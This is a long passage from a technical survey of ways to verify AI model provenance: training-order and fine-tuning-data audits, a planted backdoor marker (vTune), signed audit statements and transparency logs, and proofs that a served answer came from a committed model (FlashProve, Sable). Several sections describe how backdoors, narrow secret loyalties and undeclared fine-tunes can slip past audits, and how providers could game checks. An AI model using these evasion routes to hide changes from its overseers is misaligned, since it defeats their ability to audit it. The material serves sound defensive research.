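log(μ(xᵢ) / μ₀(xᵢ)) and tᵢ

Here μ(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model gives to training example i, μ₀(xᵢ) is the probability that an unrelated reference model gives to it, and tᵢ is the example's place in the training order. The reference model corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others, which cuts the number of queries about tenfold. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model will favour later examples only by chance, so the p-value is valid whatever the data contains.

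The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of 0.16 over 10,000 examples, which is not statistically significant, but about 10⁻²³ over a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The three weakest results for Pythia came from fine-tunes that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

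The test also found an apparent error in a published training history. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its predictions match the order of the version that still contains duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A test on a finished model can therefore refute a false statement about its training data, as long as someone kept a record of the data order.

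A lab that uses the test to support a claim about its own model should have to commit to the order before training. Otherwise it could choose an order afterwards to fit the finished weights.

Another version needs only text that the suspect model has written. The developer repeats the last part of the original model's training with the data in other orders, then checks whether the text is more probable under that model than under the repeats. The three OLMo 2 mid-training runs, which differ in their seeds, allowed a test of this without new training. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1B model and 0.001 for the 7B model. In experiments with tiny models, however, the method lost its power after fine-tuning on 1% as many documents as the original training used.

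### Fine-tuning data inferred from answers

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, ask whether someone fine-tuned a model on a particular owner's data. Their Distribution Provenance Audit, published in August 2026, needs only the model's answers and a sample of that data:

1. The auditor sends blank questions or neutral openings such as "however", so that the prompt doesn't suggest a topic.
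2. It makes new prompts by slightly varying the answers, and continues until it has about 2,000 answers.
3. It scores how closely the answers resemble the owner's sample.
4. It recomputes the score on many random resamples of both texts, and reports that the data was used only if the lower 95% confidence bound is above 0.5.

The score is

Δ = m / e^(kγ)

where m measures similarity of meaning, γ measures how much the two vocabularies differ, and k is a constant. Both m and γ give weight to words that are more common in the text than in general language. A high score therefore requires the same subject matter and similar wording.

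Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama3-8B on medical text or US court judgments, usually 7,000 entries at a time. For comparison, they used text from another source in the same field, such as Arizona judgments for a model trained on Delaware ones. The audit detected 95.62% of real uses and wrongly reported use in 4.38% of the other cases. It still worked when the trainer had paraphrased the data or passed its content through a second model. The error rates are averages over a range of thresholds that performed well on these datasets, so they may be higher on new data.

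A positive result does not show exactly which files the model was trained on. In some tests, the owner's sample and the training data came from the same source but had no records in common, and the audit was still positive. Huang and colleagues intended this, because an owner rarely knows which records someone took. But a lab that replaced its declared dataset with different records from the same website would probably also pass the audit.

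Small additions to the training data are also hard to detect. In a test on mixtures of Delaware and Arizona judgments, the highest-scoring of five candidate mixtures had the right proportions, but the candidates were 25 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues warn that the evidence weakens when a small share of the owner's data is mixed into a lot of other text.

### A marker planted by the customer

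A customer who supplies the fine-tuning data can prepare a test in advance. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues) adds a harmless backdoor to about 0.5% of the examples. Each marked example has the same trigger phrase at the end of the question and the same improbable phrase, the signature, at the start of the answer. After the fine-tune, the customer sends the model about ten questions that contain the trigger and counts the signatures in its answers. A provider that returned the original model would fail this test.

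The null hypothesis is that the provider guessed the signature. If q is the chance that the best possible guess is correct, and the customer wants at least s signatures from N questions, the p-value is the probability that a binomial variable with parameters N and q is at least s. The reported p-values are mostly around 10⁻⁴⁰. But all the questions share one signature, so a provider that guessed it could pass on every question. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how improbable the signature is, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from 1,600 sampled phrases.

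The tests covered Gemma 2B and two Llama 2 models on seven datasets. For Gemma and the smaller Llama model, the signature appeared in at least 88% of triggered answers in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. In the worst combination, it appeared in 36%. It appeared every time in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

Passing the test does not show that the provider completed the job. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't confirm the number of passes over the data, or whether the provider trained all the weights or used LoRA. It also can't confirm that the provider used all the data. In one experiment, five marked examples were enough for Gemma to learn the signature. If 50 of 10,000 examples are marked, a provider that trains on a random tenth has a 57% chance of including at least five.

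The marker is hard for the provider to find. GPT-4o missed it in all seven full datasets. But a provider can hide a backdoor from the customer just as well. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes an employee who adds one to the training set and removes it from the record after training. The customer can't detect the backdoor without knowing its trigger, and the backdoor wouldn't stop the *vTune* marker from working.

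### Why evidence of descent does not exclude an extra step

Take a layer with three hidden units, each with two weights. The lab fine-tunes the base model as declared, then secretly fine-tunes it a little more:

| Unit | Base model | After the declared fine-tune | After the extra fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3.1, 0.9) | (3.1, 1.0) |
| 2 | (−2, 4) | (−2.1, 4.0) | (−2.1, 4.1) |
| 3 | (1, −5) | (1.0, −4.8) | (1.2, −4.8) |

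In both fine-tuned models, every unit still pairs with the base unit in the same position. Both have a correlation of 1 and the same p-value, so the independence test cannot distinguish the declared model from the altered one.

A short extra fine-tune would normally leave the other evidence intact too. The model would still show slightly stronger memorization of later pre-training examples, its output would resemble the declared dataset, and it would produce the customer's signature. Llemma's descent was detectable even after 750 billion extra tokens, and a secret fine-tune on 10 million tokens would be 75,000 times smaller. Because people who take a model often fine-tune it, researchers design tests of descent to work after further training, which makes the tests poor at detecting that training.

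A tester can support the claim that one model descends from another by rejecting the null hypothesis that the two are unrelated. The tester can't support the claim that nothing else was done to the model in the same way, because that claim has to be the null hypothesis, and failing to reject it shows only that the test found no evidence of extra training.

How well any test can do depends on how much honest models vary. Let P be the distribution of what the tester might observe after an honest run, and Q the distribution after a run with an inserted step. If the test wrongly rejects a share α of honest models, its chance of catching the insertion is at most

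α + TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. If α is 1% and the distance is 3%, no test can catch the insertion more than 4% of the time. If the training is exactly repeatable, P shrinks to a single set of weights and any change to them is visible, but only to someone who reruns the training.

An auditor who has a checkpoint from before the suspect stage can compare the finished model with it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses the base model and five clean fine-tunes to look for a backdoor that makes a model agree with a user's wrong suggestions. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model's answers with those of its base, but assumes that the auditor's list of tasks includes the affected one. Each method tests for a particular kind of change, so a negative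 result is only weak evidence against other kinds.

Access to the training data also helps detection but doesn't guarantee it. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an auditing agent that had the fine-tuning data and could query the model from before and after fine-tuning. The agent flagged the model in 56.2% of its audits of adversarial fine-tunes, at a threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate on harmless ones.

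In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger reported that black-box audits largely missed narrowly trained loyalties, while monitoring the training data could find examples that had instilled them. Labs therefore have good reason to keep their training data even if nobody plans to audit it soon. An auditor who becomes suspicious later can search the data if it was saved, but can't reliably recover it from the weights.

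Data monitoring can miss harmful examples that look innocent, like the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments. It also fails if someone removes the harmful examples before the auditor arrives, so saved training data needs commitments and an execution check like any other record.

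## How lab and auditor statements are tied to one model

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model from statements like "we evaluated this model and found no insecure code". A lab produces many checkpoints before a release, and "this model" could mean any of them. To make the statement checkable, the writer has to replace "this model" with a commitment to one set of weights and sign the statement.

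### An example statement

Suppose an auditor tests M, the model from the four-stage pipeline whose chain of records ends in the hash h₄. The auditor could sign this statement:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Weights | c(M), computed from a list of the hashes of all the model's files |
| Pipeline record | h₄, with its entry number in the transparency log |
| Claim | The model wrote code with a listed security flaw in 0 of 3,000 tasks |
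| Method | Tasks drawn at random from a private pool on 3 November 2026, after the lab logged c(M); hash of the tasks; version of the code scanner |
| Scope | Python tasks in English, full-precision weights, no tools |
| Signer | The auditor's name and public key |
| Date | 9 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 9 May 2027 |

The signature covers every field, so nobody can move the claim to another model or remove the limits on its scope. A verifier should also check that the last record behind h₄ has c(M) as its output. Otherwise the lab could combine a good evaluation of one model with the clean history of another.

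The claim gives a count because no one could check a verdict such as "safe". If the model fails none of 3,000 random tasks, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of that kind. The result does not apply to tasks in other programming languages or tasks that contain a secret trigger.

The statement's scope specifies the full-precision weights because a compressed copy has different bytes and may behave differently. If the lab adds a LoRA adapter, the statement no longer describes the combination. The auditor would have to test the weights and adapter together and list both hashes.

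An auditor that can only send prompts to the lab's servers should say so in the scope, because it needs separate evidence that the answers came from M.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the auditor's private key signed exactly these fields, so the auditor can't easily deny the claim later.

The signature doesn't show that the claim is true. The auditor might have lied, used a faulty scanner or lost control of its key. It might have run ten tests and reported only the best result. It might not be independent, because a lab could set up an auditing firm and give it a valid key.

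CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an AI security industry coalition, recommends the claimant model, in which a user first decides whose claims to trust, then checks the signature, and trusts the signer less if a claim turns out to be false. This gives signers a reason to be careful, but only if people can discover false claims. If a lab signs a false statement that it did no extra training, a user may never find out, so the statement is more credible if a replay, a proof or a hardware-signed report supports it.

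CoSAI also overstates the benefits to developers. The guidance says that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature can help show who released which file, but not that they took proper care in training the model.

### The OpenSSF model-signing format

A model usually comes as a folder of files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a way to sign the whole folder at once. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation. The process has four steps:

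1. The publisher's software hashes every file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest. It can also compute a root hash, which serves as a short name for the whole model.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and keeps the signature in a separate file, so the model files don't change.
4. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

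The signature file has three layers, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. The innermost layer is the manifest, written in a standard format for claims about software. The middle layer is an envelope containing the manifest and the signature. The outer layer, called a Sigstore bundle, adds the information users need to check who signed.

Because one signature covers the complete list, an attacker can't mix files from two releases. The user's software should also reject any file that isn't on the list. An unlisted adapter or loading script could change the model's behaviour while every listed file still matched its hash.

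#### Keys and identities

A publisher can sign with a long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a short-lived certificate instead. The developer or the training job proves its identity through an existing login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name, which makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model under that name. Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because they also receive proof that the signature is in the log.

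CoSAI points out that an attacker may have to compromise both the system that produces the model and the one that signs it. This is useful protection against outsiders, but it does little against a dishonest lab, which runs its own training and can sign in its own name.

#### When to sign

CoSAI recommends signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. If the two root hashes differ, the lab has to explain the change. It might have converted the files to another format, or someone might have added a fine-tuning step. A lab that signed only at publication would give the altered model a valid signature and leave no evidence of the change.

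### Three classes of claim

CoSAI divides signed claims about models into three classes:

- An integrity claim gives the model's hash, so that users can detect later changes.
- A provenance claim names the process and inputs that produced the model.
- A property claim describes the model itself, for example its score on a test.

The auditor's example statement is a property claim that refers to the lab's provenance claim, h₄. CoSAI lets third parties add claims in separate statements, so the auditor doesn't have to change the lab's manifest.

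An OMS signature covers only a model's integrity unless the publisher adds other claims. Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format in June 2025 with a place for extra fields, which they planned to support later. These fields would include training data sources and the hardware used.

In CoSAI's template for a provenance claim, the signer states that a model "has been generated by following process P with inputs I". A lab that left out a secret fine-tune could argue that it never said P and I were complete. To support the claim that nothing else was used, the signer also has to state that P and I include every step and every input.

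C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a standard for tracing photos and videos. A signed manifest lists a model's "ingredients", which are the base model and fine-tuning dataset for a fine-tuned model, or the previous checkpoint and training data for a checkpoint. A lab that made a manifest for each stage would have a chain much like the worked example's. But C2PA also accepts a manifest for the final model alone, and a verifier who has only that can't check the links between stages.

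CoSAI describes three levels of adoption. Organisations begin by signing files, then link each model's signature to those of the models it depends on, and finally add structured claims that software can check against a policy. Suppliers will often be at different levels. When a supplier's records are missing, CoSAI advises users to rely on the checks that are still possible. That is sensible for everyday security, but a single undocumented stage could hide an inserted step.

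### A gate that checks the claims

Signed claims have little effect if nobody checks them before using a model. In March 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed a "promotion gate", a program that examines every outside model before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate reads the training claims described earlier and a set of release claims, which cover the model's name and hash, its file format, any accompanying code, the results of security scans and evaluations, and the permissions it needs.

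The gate checks signatures where they exist, blocks file formats that can run code when loaded, and scans the files for malicious content. It can also use warnings from other security tools, such as an alert about an unexpected attempt to connect to the internet. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a checkpoint from a public hub. The checkpoint is unsigned, and its format can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, so that the team can convert it to a safer format or ask for a signature. If the organisation also loads the checkpoint in an isolated test environment and it behaves suspiciously, the gate blocks it.

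A model with missing claims is quarantined instead of refused, because the designers don't assume that every legitimate model has signed provenance. An organisation that needs proof of provenance could set a stricter policy, refusing any model without a complete pipeline record and accepting evaluations only from named auditors. Without such rules, a trusted lab could sign false training claims and pass.

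The proposal includes a plan for testing the gate but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test it on compromised software packages, malicious files from the Hugging Face model hub and backdoored checkpoints. They will count a step in an attack as covered if at least one of the gate's policies responds to it. A step could therefore count as covered even if the gate quarantined a backdoored model only because it lacked a signature, so the planned count of false alarms on clean models will be important.

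### Different records for different auditors

Suppose a lab has secretly fine-tuned a model on customers' messages. It gives a privacy auditor a four-stage record that omits this step and a safety auditor a five-stage record that includes it. Both records are signed and end in c(M). If neither auditor replays the training, they can discover the conflict only by comparing records.

*RFC 9943*, a proposed internet standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a transparency log that makes this comparison possible. Every statement names an issuer (here the lab) and a subject (here the model). The log operator checks the signature, adds the statement and returns a signed receipt, which includes a Merkle path to show that the statement is in the log.

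If both auditors reject any record without a receipt, the lab has to log both versions. Either auditor can then look up everything the lab has registered about M and find the other record. For this to work, the auditors have to close three loopholes:

- The issuer chooses the subject's name, so the lab could file the two records under different names. The auditors should insist that the name include c(M).
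- The lab could use a different log for each auditor, so they have to agree on which logs count.
- The lab may log only the hash of a confidential record. The auditors would then see two different hashes for one model and would have to ask what each one stands for.

The log operator could also cheat by showing each auditor a different version of the log, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. The operator signs each version's Merkle root. If two auditors compare roots for the same number of entries and the roots differ, the two signatures prove that the operator cheated. If one auditor has a newer root, the operator has to supply a consistency proof, which shows that the longer log begins with all the entries of the shorter one, in the same order.

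Someone has to make this comparison because a receipt, which users can check without contacting the log, looks equally valid in either version. Birkholz and colleagues require logs to prevent equivocation but let operators choose how, such as through trusted hardware or agreement among several computers.

If a lab tells every auditor the same lie, the log can't reveal it, but it keeps the lab's signed statement for anyone who later finds evidence against it.

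### Withdrawing a statement

Suppose the auditor discovers in January that its scanner missed a common security flaw. It can't delete the November statement from the log, and the old signature remains valid. To withdraw the earlier claim, it registers a new statement with the same issuer and subject and gives the reason. Birkholz and colleagues recommend a new statement whenever an issuer learns that an artifact's quality has changed. Both statements stay in the log, so the auditor can't deny making the first one.

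The lab can't withdraw the auditor's statement, though it can publish its own reply. Users then have to decide whom to trust.

A user who has only the November statement and its receipt will find nothing wrong with them. To learn about the withdrawal, the user has to query the log for later entries about M. A dishonest server could hide those entries, although some kinds of log can prove that an entry doesn't exist. The expiry date limits the harm, because even a user who never hears about the withdrawal will stop relying on the statement in May.

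### Committing to the model before the test

The method field in the example records that the auditor drew the tasks after the lab logged c(M). *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly an audit can fail when this order is reversed.

In some schemes, a company uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a secret model meets a standard, such as a minimum accuracy. These schemes are unsafe if the auditor reveals the test data before the company commits to a model. The company can then prepare a model that does well on the test data and badly on everything else. Its proof would still be correct, because the committed model gets the stated score on that data.

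In the experiments, the company did this entirely through its choice of training data. It then trained the model normally, so it could also have given a valid proof of training. A pipeline record would have been accurate too, and an auditor could have found the problem only by examining the data. Comparing summary statistics may not be enough, because the doctored training sets regularly passed standard tests of whether they resembled the audit data.

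Luck and colleagues used six public datasets, including census, credit and crime records. Most of the audit sets had 1,000 entries, and the models in the main tests were decision trees. In one case, the model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. In another test, models appeared almost perfectly fair to men and women during the audit, but outside it their decisions depended almost entirely on sex. Some attacks worked when the company knew only a small part of the audit set. Preliminary experiments suggest that variations of the attacks also work on neural networks. All six datasets are tables about people or places, so the gap may be larger or smaller for language models.

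The paper also reviews nine published schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be vulnerable if auditors used public datasets, as the schemes' designers had suggested. The other three resisted this kind of attack. The problem is that a proof about one dataset provides little evidence about other data if the company knew the dataset beforehand. Luck and colleagues don't dispute the cryptography in any of the schemes.

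#### The remedy

A sound audit has three steps, in this order:

1. The company commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of test data.
3. The company proves how the committed model performs on that sample.

The company can no longer fit the model to the test, so ordinary statistics apply. With n test examples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than δ is at most

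2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 examples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than 2 percentage points is about 0.07%. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, it adds this 2-point margin and accepts any model that measures 7% or less. A model whose true error rate is above 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Halving the margin to 1 point while keeping the same 0.07% chance takes four times as many examples, or 40,000.

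The auditor needs new data for every audit, because the company has seen the old sample and could build its next model to fit it. The auditor should also log failures, so the company can't quietly keep submitting models until one passes by chance.

The log shows outsiders when the lab registered c(M), but in the example they must trust the auditor about when it drew the tasks. To let them confirm the order themselves, the auditor could commit to its pool of tasks in advance and choose among them with a public random number released after the lab's entry.

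Even a fresh sample is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, so passing the audit doesn't rule one out.

Some certificates don't use test data. For example, a company can prove that it correctly followed differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. But Luck and colleagues found that the company can still weaken this protection through its choice of training data. They suggest having people sign their own records, and leave a full design to future work.

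### Current practice

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has put an OMS signature on every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model hub to do this at scale. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, lists Google's Kaggle as another hub adopting it. Users can confirm from these signatures that a download is what the publisher released, but not how the publisher trained it.

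Apache Sourcelume is an attempt to standardise that missing information. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, November 2026) introduced a training record to accompany a model, and a small sample model to demonstrate it. The developer lists each dataset, with its number of tokens and share of the total, and links it to a separate record of the dataset's origin and licence. The developer must also describe the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. A lab that chose "complete" but left something out would therefore have made a false statement.

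"Full provenance" here means full documentation of the data. Nierbeck and Goodyear say that Sourcelume doesn't determine whether licensing claims are true. The fields they describe also omit the random seeds and the data order, which a verifier would need to repeat the training exactly.

Labs usually publish a new model's evaluations in a report called a system card. The tests it describes aren't always run on the exact model that the lab releases. OpenAI's card for o1, from December 2024, names two checkpoints. Outside testers examined the earlier one, which OpenAI trained further before release. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reports tests on several snapshots from different points in training. Neither card gives a hash of the weights tested, so even someone with the released weights couldn't confirm which results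 apply to them.

European rules don't require much more. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a "Model authenticity" entry for evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity "where available". The examples are a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, and a web address if it offers the model as a service. A hash identifies the model but contains no evidence about its training. The form recommends a general description of the training process in about 400 words.

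Another entry covers any general-purpose models already on the market that the developer modified. If Cursor had filled in the form for its coding model, it would have named Kimi K2.5 here. Businesses that build on a model are entitled to see this entry, but only the EU's AI Office and national authorities may see the one on authenticity, and only if the AI Office requests it.

Under the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, developers must record the information in the form but don't have to use the form itself. They keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market and protect them from "unintended alterations". That wording doesn't cover deliberate changes by the developer, which a transparency log would expose. The chapter also exempts many open-source models unless they pose systemic risk, although these are the models whose files any user could check against a hash.

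For a model offered as a service, a web address is much weaker evidence than a hash, because the developer can replace the model without changing the address.

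## Whether the model being served is the committed one

Most users reach a model through a company's servers, so they have no model file to run the release check on. The company can change what runs on those servers at any time after it logs the last record, so an auditor's statement signed in November may describe a model that customers no longer get in December.

### Changes after the final commitment

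Many of these changes save the provider money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several that a customer would struggle to notice from the text alone: a smaller model at busy times, a compressed copy, skipped layers, a shortened conversation history, a lower limit on reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar question. The lab might also add an adapter, merge in another model, put a newer model behind the old name, or rewrite the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's message.

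Only some of these change the committed weights:

| Change | Effect on the weight file | How the lab could declare it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to fewer bits | New file | A stage that fixes the program, the number format and any sample text used to tune the rounding |
| Merging with another model | New file | A stage with two input commitments and the mixing proportions |
| Adapter loaded beside the weights | None | A commitment to the adapter, with its own training records |
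| New system prompt or sampling rule | None | A commitment to the text or settings |
| Silent update | New file under the old name | New stages and a new log entry |
| Substituted model | None, but the server no longer uses the file | A separate pipeline record under a different name |

A lab can serve a model with an adapter in two ways. If the server keeps the adapter's matrices B and A separate from the base weights W, the file for W still matches its commitment. If the lab saves W + BA as a new file, the hash changes. Both versions give the same answers apart from rounding, but a verifier who hashes only the base weights would miss the separate adapter.

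Compression is the easiest change to prove. The lab adds a fifth record with input c(M) and output c(M₄), where M₄ is the compressed model, and anyone with M can repeat the stage without training anything. The record matters because a compressed model can behave differently even when its test scores barely change. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compared two common 8-bit versions of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original. The 8-bit versions' most likely next token differed from the original's at 4.5% and 6.1% of positions in a standard test text, but their scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, fell by at most 0.2 points.

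The lab can add the settings to the chain as well. If h₅ is the hash after compression, the lab logs

h₆ = H(h₅, c(adapter), c(system prompt), c(sampling rule))

and logs a new value whenever one of them changes. Customers can then see when something changed, even if the prompt stays secret. They still can't tell whether the server uses the logged model and settings.

### Substitution in real services

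Some of the best evidence of substitution comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without documenting where the answers come from. Many of their users are in places the official providers don't serve. The researchers started with papers from two 2024 conferences and searched GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses. They found 17 services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

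They then tested eight models on each of three popular resellers, for 24 combinations. In one test, they compared benchmark scores with those from the official service. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through all three resellers. In another test, they sent questions designed to distinguish between models and compared the answers with a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the answers did not match the advertised model, and in three more they were unusually far from the official model's answers.

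A poor benchmark score could come from a faulty service as well as from a different model, so Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only where the answers matched a specific other model. They say that even a match doesn't prove which model was running or that the reseller meant to deceive. Their results cover a limited period and don't extend to the other 14 services. Still, some resold models scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness as the official version and others scored lower, and these differences are large enough to mislead safety research.

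The researchers did not ask the resellers for comment, because a warning might have led the resellers to change their services. They notified the official providers and the affected papers' authors, and received what they describe as partial acknowledgment. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the paper came out.

If a customer trusts the lab and suspects only the reseller, a signature would solve much of the problem. The lab could sign each answer together with the prompt and the model's name, and the reseller could not forge that signature. But if the customer suspects the lab, as Song points out, its signature is only a statement from the party that might be cheating.

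A lab can also mislead people by using one name for two models. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having people choose between two anonymous answers. The score put Maverick in second place, but LMArena had ranked an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download.

Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, and the company told critics that it tries out many custom variants. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the released version, which initially ranked 32nd. If LMArena had required a commitment to the weights behind each entry, anyone could have hashed the downloadable weights and seen that they differed from those behind the original entry.

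### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove that an answer fits a committed model, and tested it on the downloadable version of Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the system as a way to detect a router that swaps in a cheaper model or an attacker who tampers with the output. Researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare helped to build it. It works in four steps:

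1. The provider converts the model into one that uses only whole numbers, with lookup tables for the curved functions.
2. It commits to the converted weights and publishes the commitment, a 6.5-megabyte download.
3. After answering a batch of requests, it runs the converted model on the same text and produces a zero-knowledge proof for each request.
4. The user checks the proof against the commitment, without needing a graphics card or the weights.

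The proofs use Reed–Solomon codes, which encode a list of numbers as a longer list so that changing any number in the original changes most of the longer one. The verifier can therefore catch a false value by checking a few random positions.

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion parameters, but it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover works only on those and loads them from main memory in pieces, so one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main results for a 4-bit version of Maverick:

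| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Verification | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving compared with ordinary serving | 72 times the GPU time across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

The ordinary service in the last row was an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. The proving speed is for batches of 24 requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 17.4 tokens per second for a single request, which would take about a minute at that speed. In a full batch, each request takes about nine seconds of GPU time, which costs half a cent at $2 per hour. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof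 for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Proving every answer would still take too much computing power for a large service. A provider with a billion requests a day, each of 1,024 tokens, would need more than 100,000 H100s for the proofs alone. It could instead prove a random sample, as long as it learns which answers were chosen only after sending them. By the same arithmetic as for training steps, if 1% of the answers came from another model, 459 random checks would almost certainly include one of them. A provider that substituted the model for only one customer would almost certainly escape detection unless that customer asked for proofs.

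### Answers that could still pass

Solberg, who built the rival system Sable, describes several limits on what a FlashProve proof covers. The prompt and answer together can't exceed 1,024 tokens. By default, the proof checks only one token, showing that it is the converted model's most likely continuation of the text before it. The proof treats that earlier text as input, so a cheaper model could have written it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's most likely choice.

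One matching token is weak evidence that the served model is the committed one rather than a similar model. The two 8-bit versions in Solberg's comparison matched the original's token at about 94–95% of positions, so if Maverick behaves similarly, a silently compressed copy would pass most single-token checks.

A mismatch doesn't prove cheating either. FlashProve's whole-number model and the 16-bit Maverick ranked different tokens highest at 6.8% of positions in one set of test texts and 9.4% in another. An honest provider serving the 16-bit model would therefore fail some checks, which it could avoid by serving the whole-number model.

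FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, so a provider could steer the choice among several likely tokens. The provider could also cut off the end of an answer, because the remaining text passes as a shorter reply.

### The role of the Lean proofs

Claude helped write FlashProve, and Anthropic says Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore used Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol meets the three requirements for a zero-knowledge proof.

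The release includes a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean. The Lean proofs establish that the slow verifier accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, so a user could run the fast one routinely and the slow one when a lot depends on the answer.

Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they describe the intended system. No formal proof covers the prover's code. A bug there can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights. Anthropic describes the work as progress, and Constantin quotes it as saying the work is "not a completed research agenda".

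### Proofs for longer answers and ordinary arithmetic

Sable, Solberg's system, covers more of the answer. It proves every token, the stopping rule, and any random choices, which follow from a seed the provider doesn't control. It handles up to 16,384 tokens. For Qwen2.5-32B and 4,096 tokens, one graphics card took 92.5 seconds to produce a proof, about 90 times as long as an ordinary 8-bit service takes for the same work. The proof cost about 6.4 cents.

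Sable's proofs are larger, at 135 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, and they don't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so for now the system suits auditors and open models. Sable also uses a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely token differed from the 16-bit original's at 13.7% of positions.

Song objects to these substitutes because they are not the models that providers normally run. In FlashProve-Next, the provider records its ordinary calculations and later proves a random sample of them, with a tolerance for rounding. The commitment covers the system prompt and sampling rule as well as the weights. This can show that the prompt stayed the same, though users still don't learn its contents.

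The weak point is that the default settings let a provider falsify just under half of the calculations, or just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. A small undeclared adapter confined to a few layers could stay under that limit.

Near the limit, each check has about a 50% chance of catching a provider, so 105 checks all miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The design makes that many because a cheating provider can retry in private until it finds a proof that passes. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is at most about

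2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

The system checks three groups of items this way, for a total of 315 checks. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% raises the total to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much proving. One of the larger reported tests took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

### Cheaper checks

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a few of the values computed inside the network. The server commits to all of these values with a Merkle tree. The client picks one output at random and checks that it follows from the values that feed into it and the committed weights:

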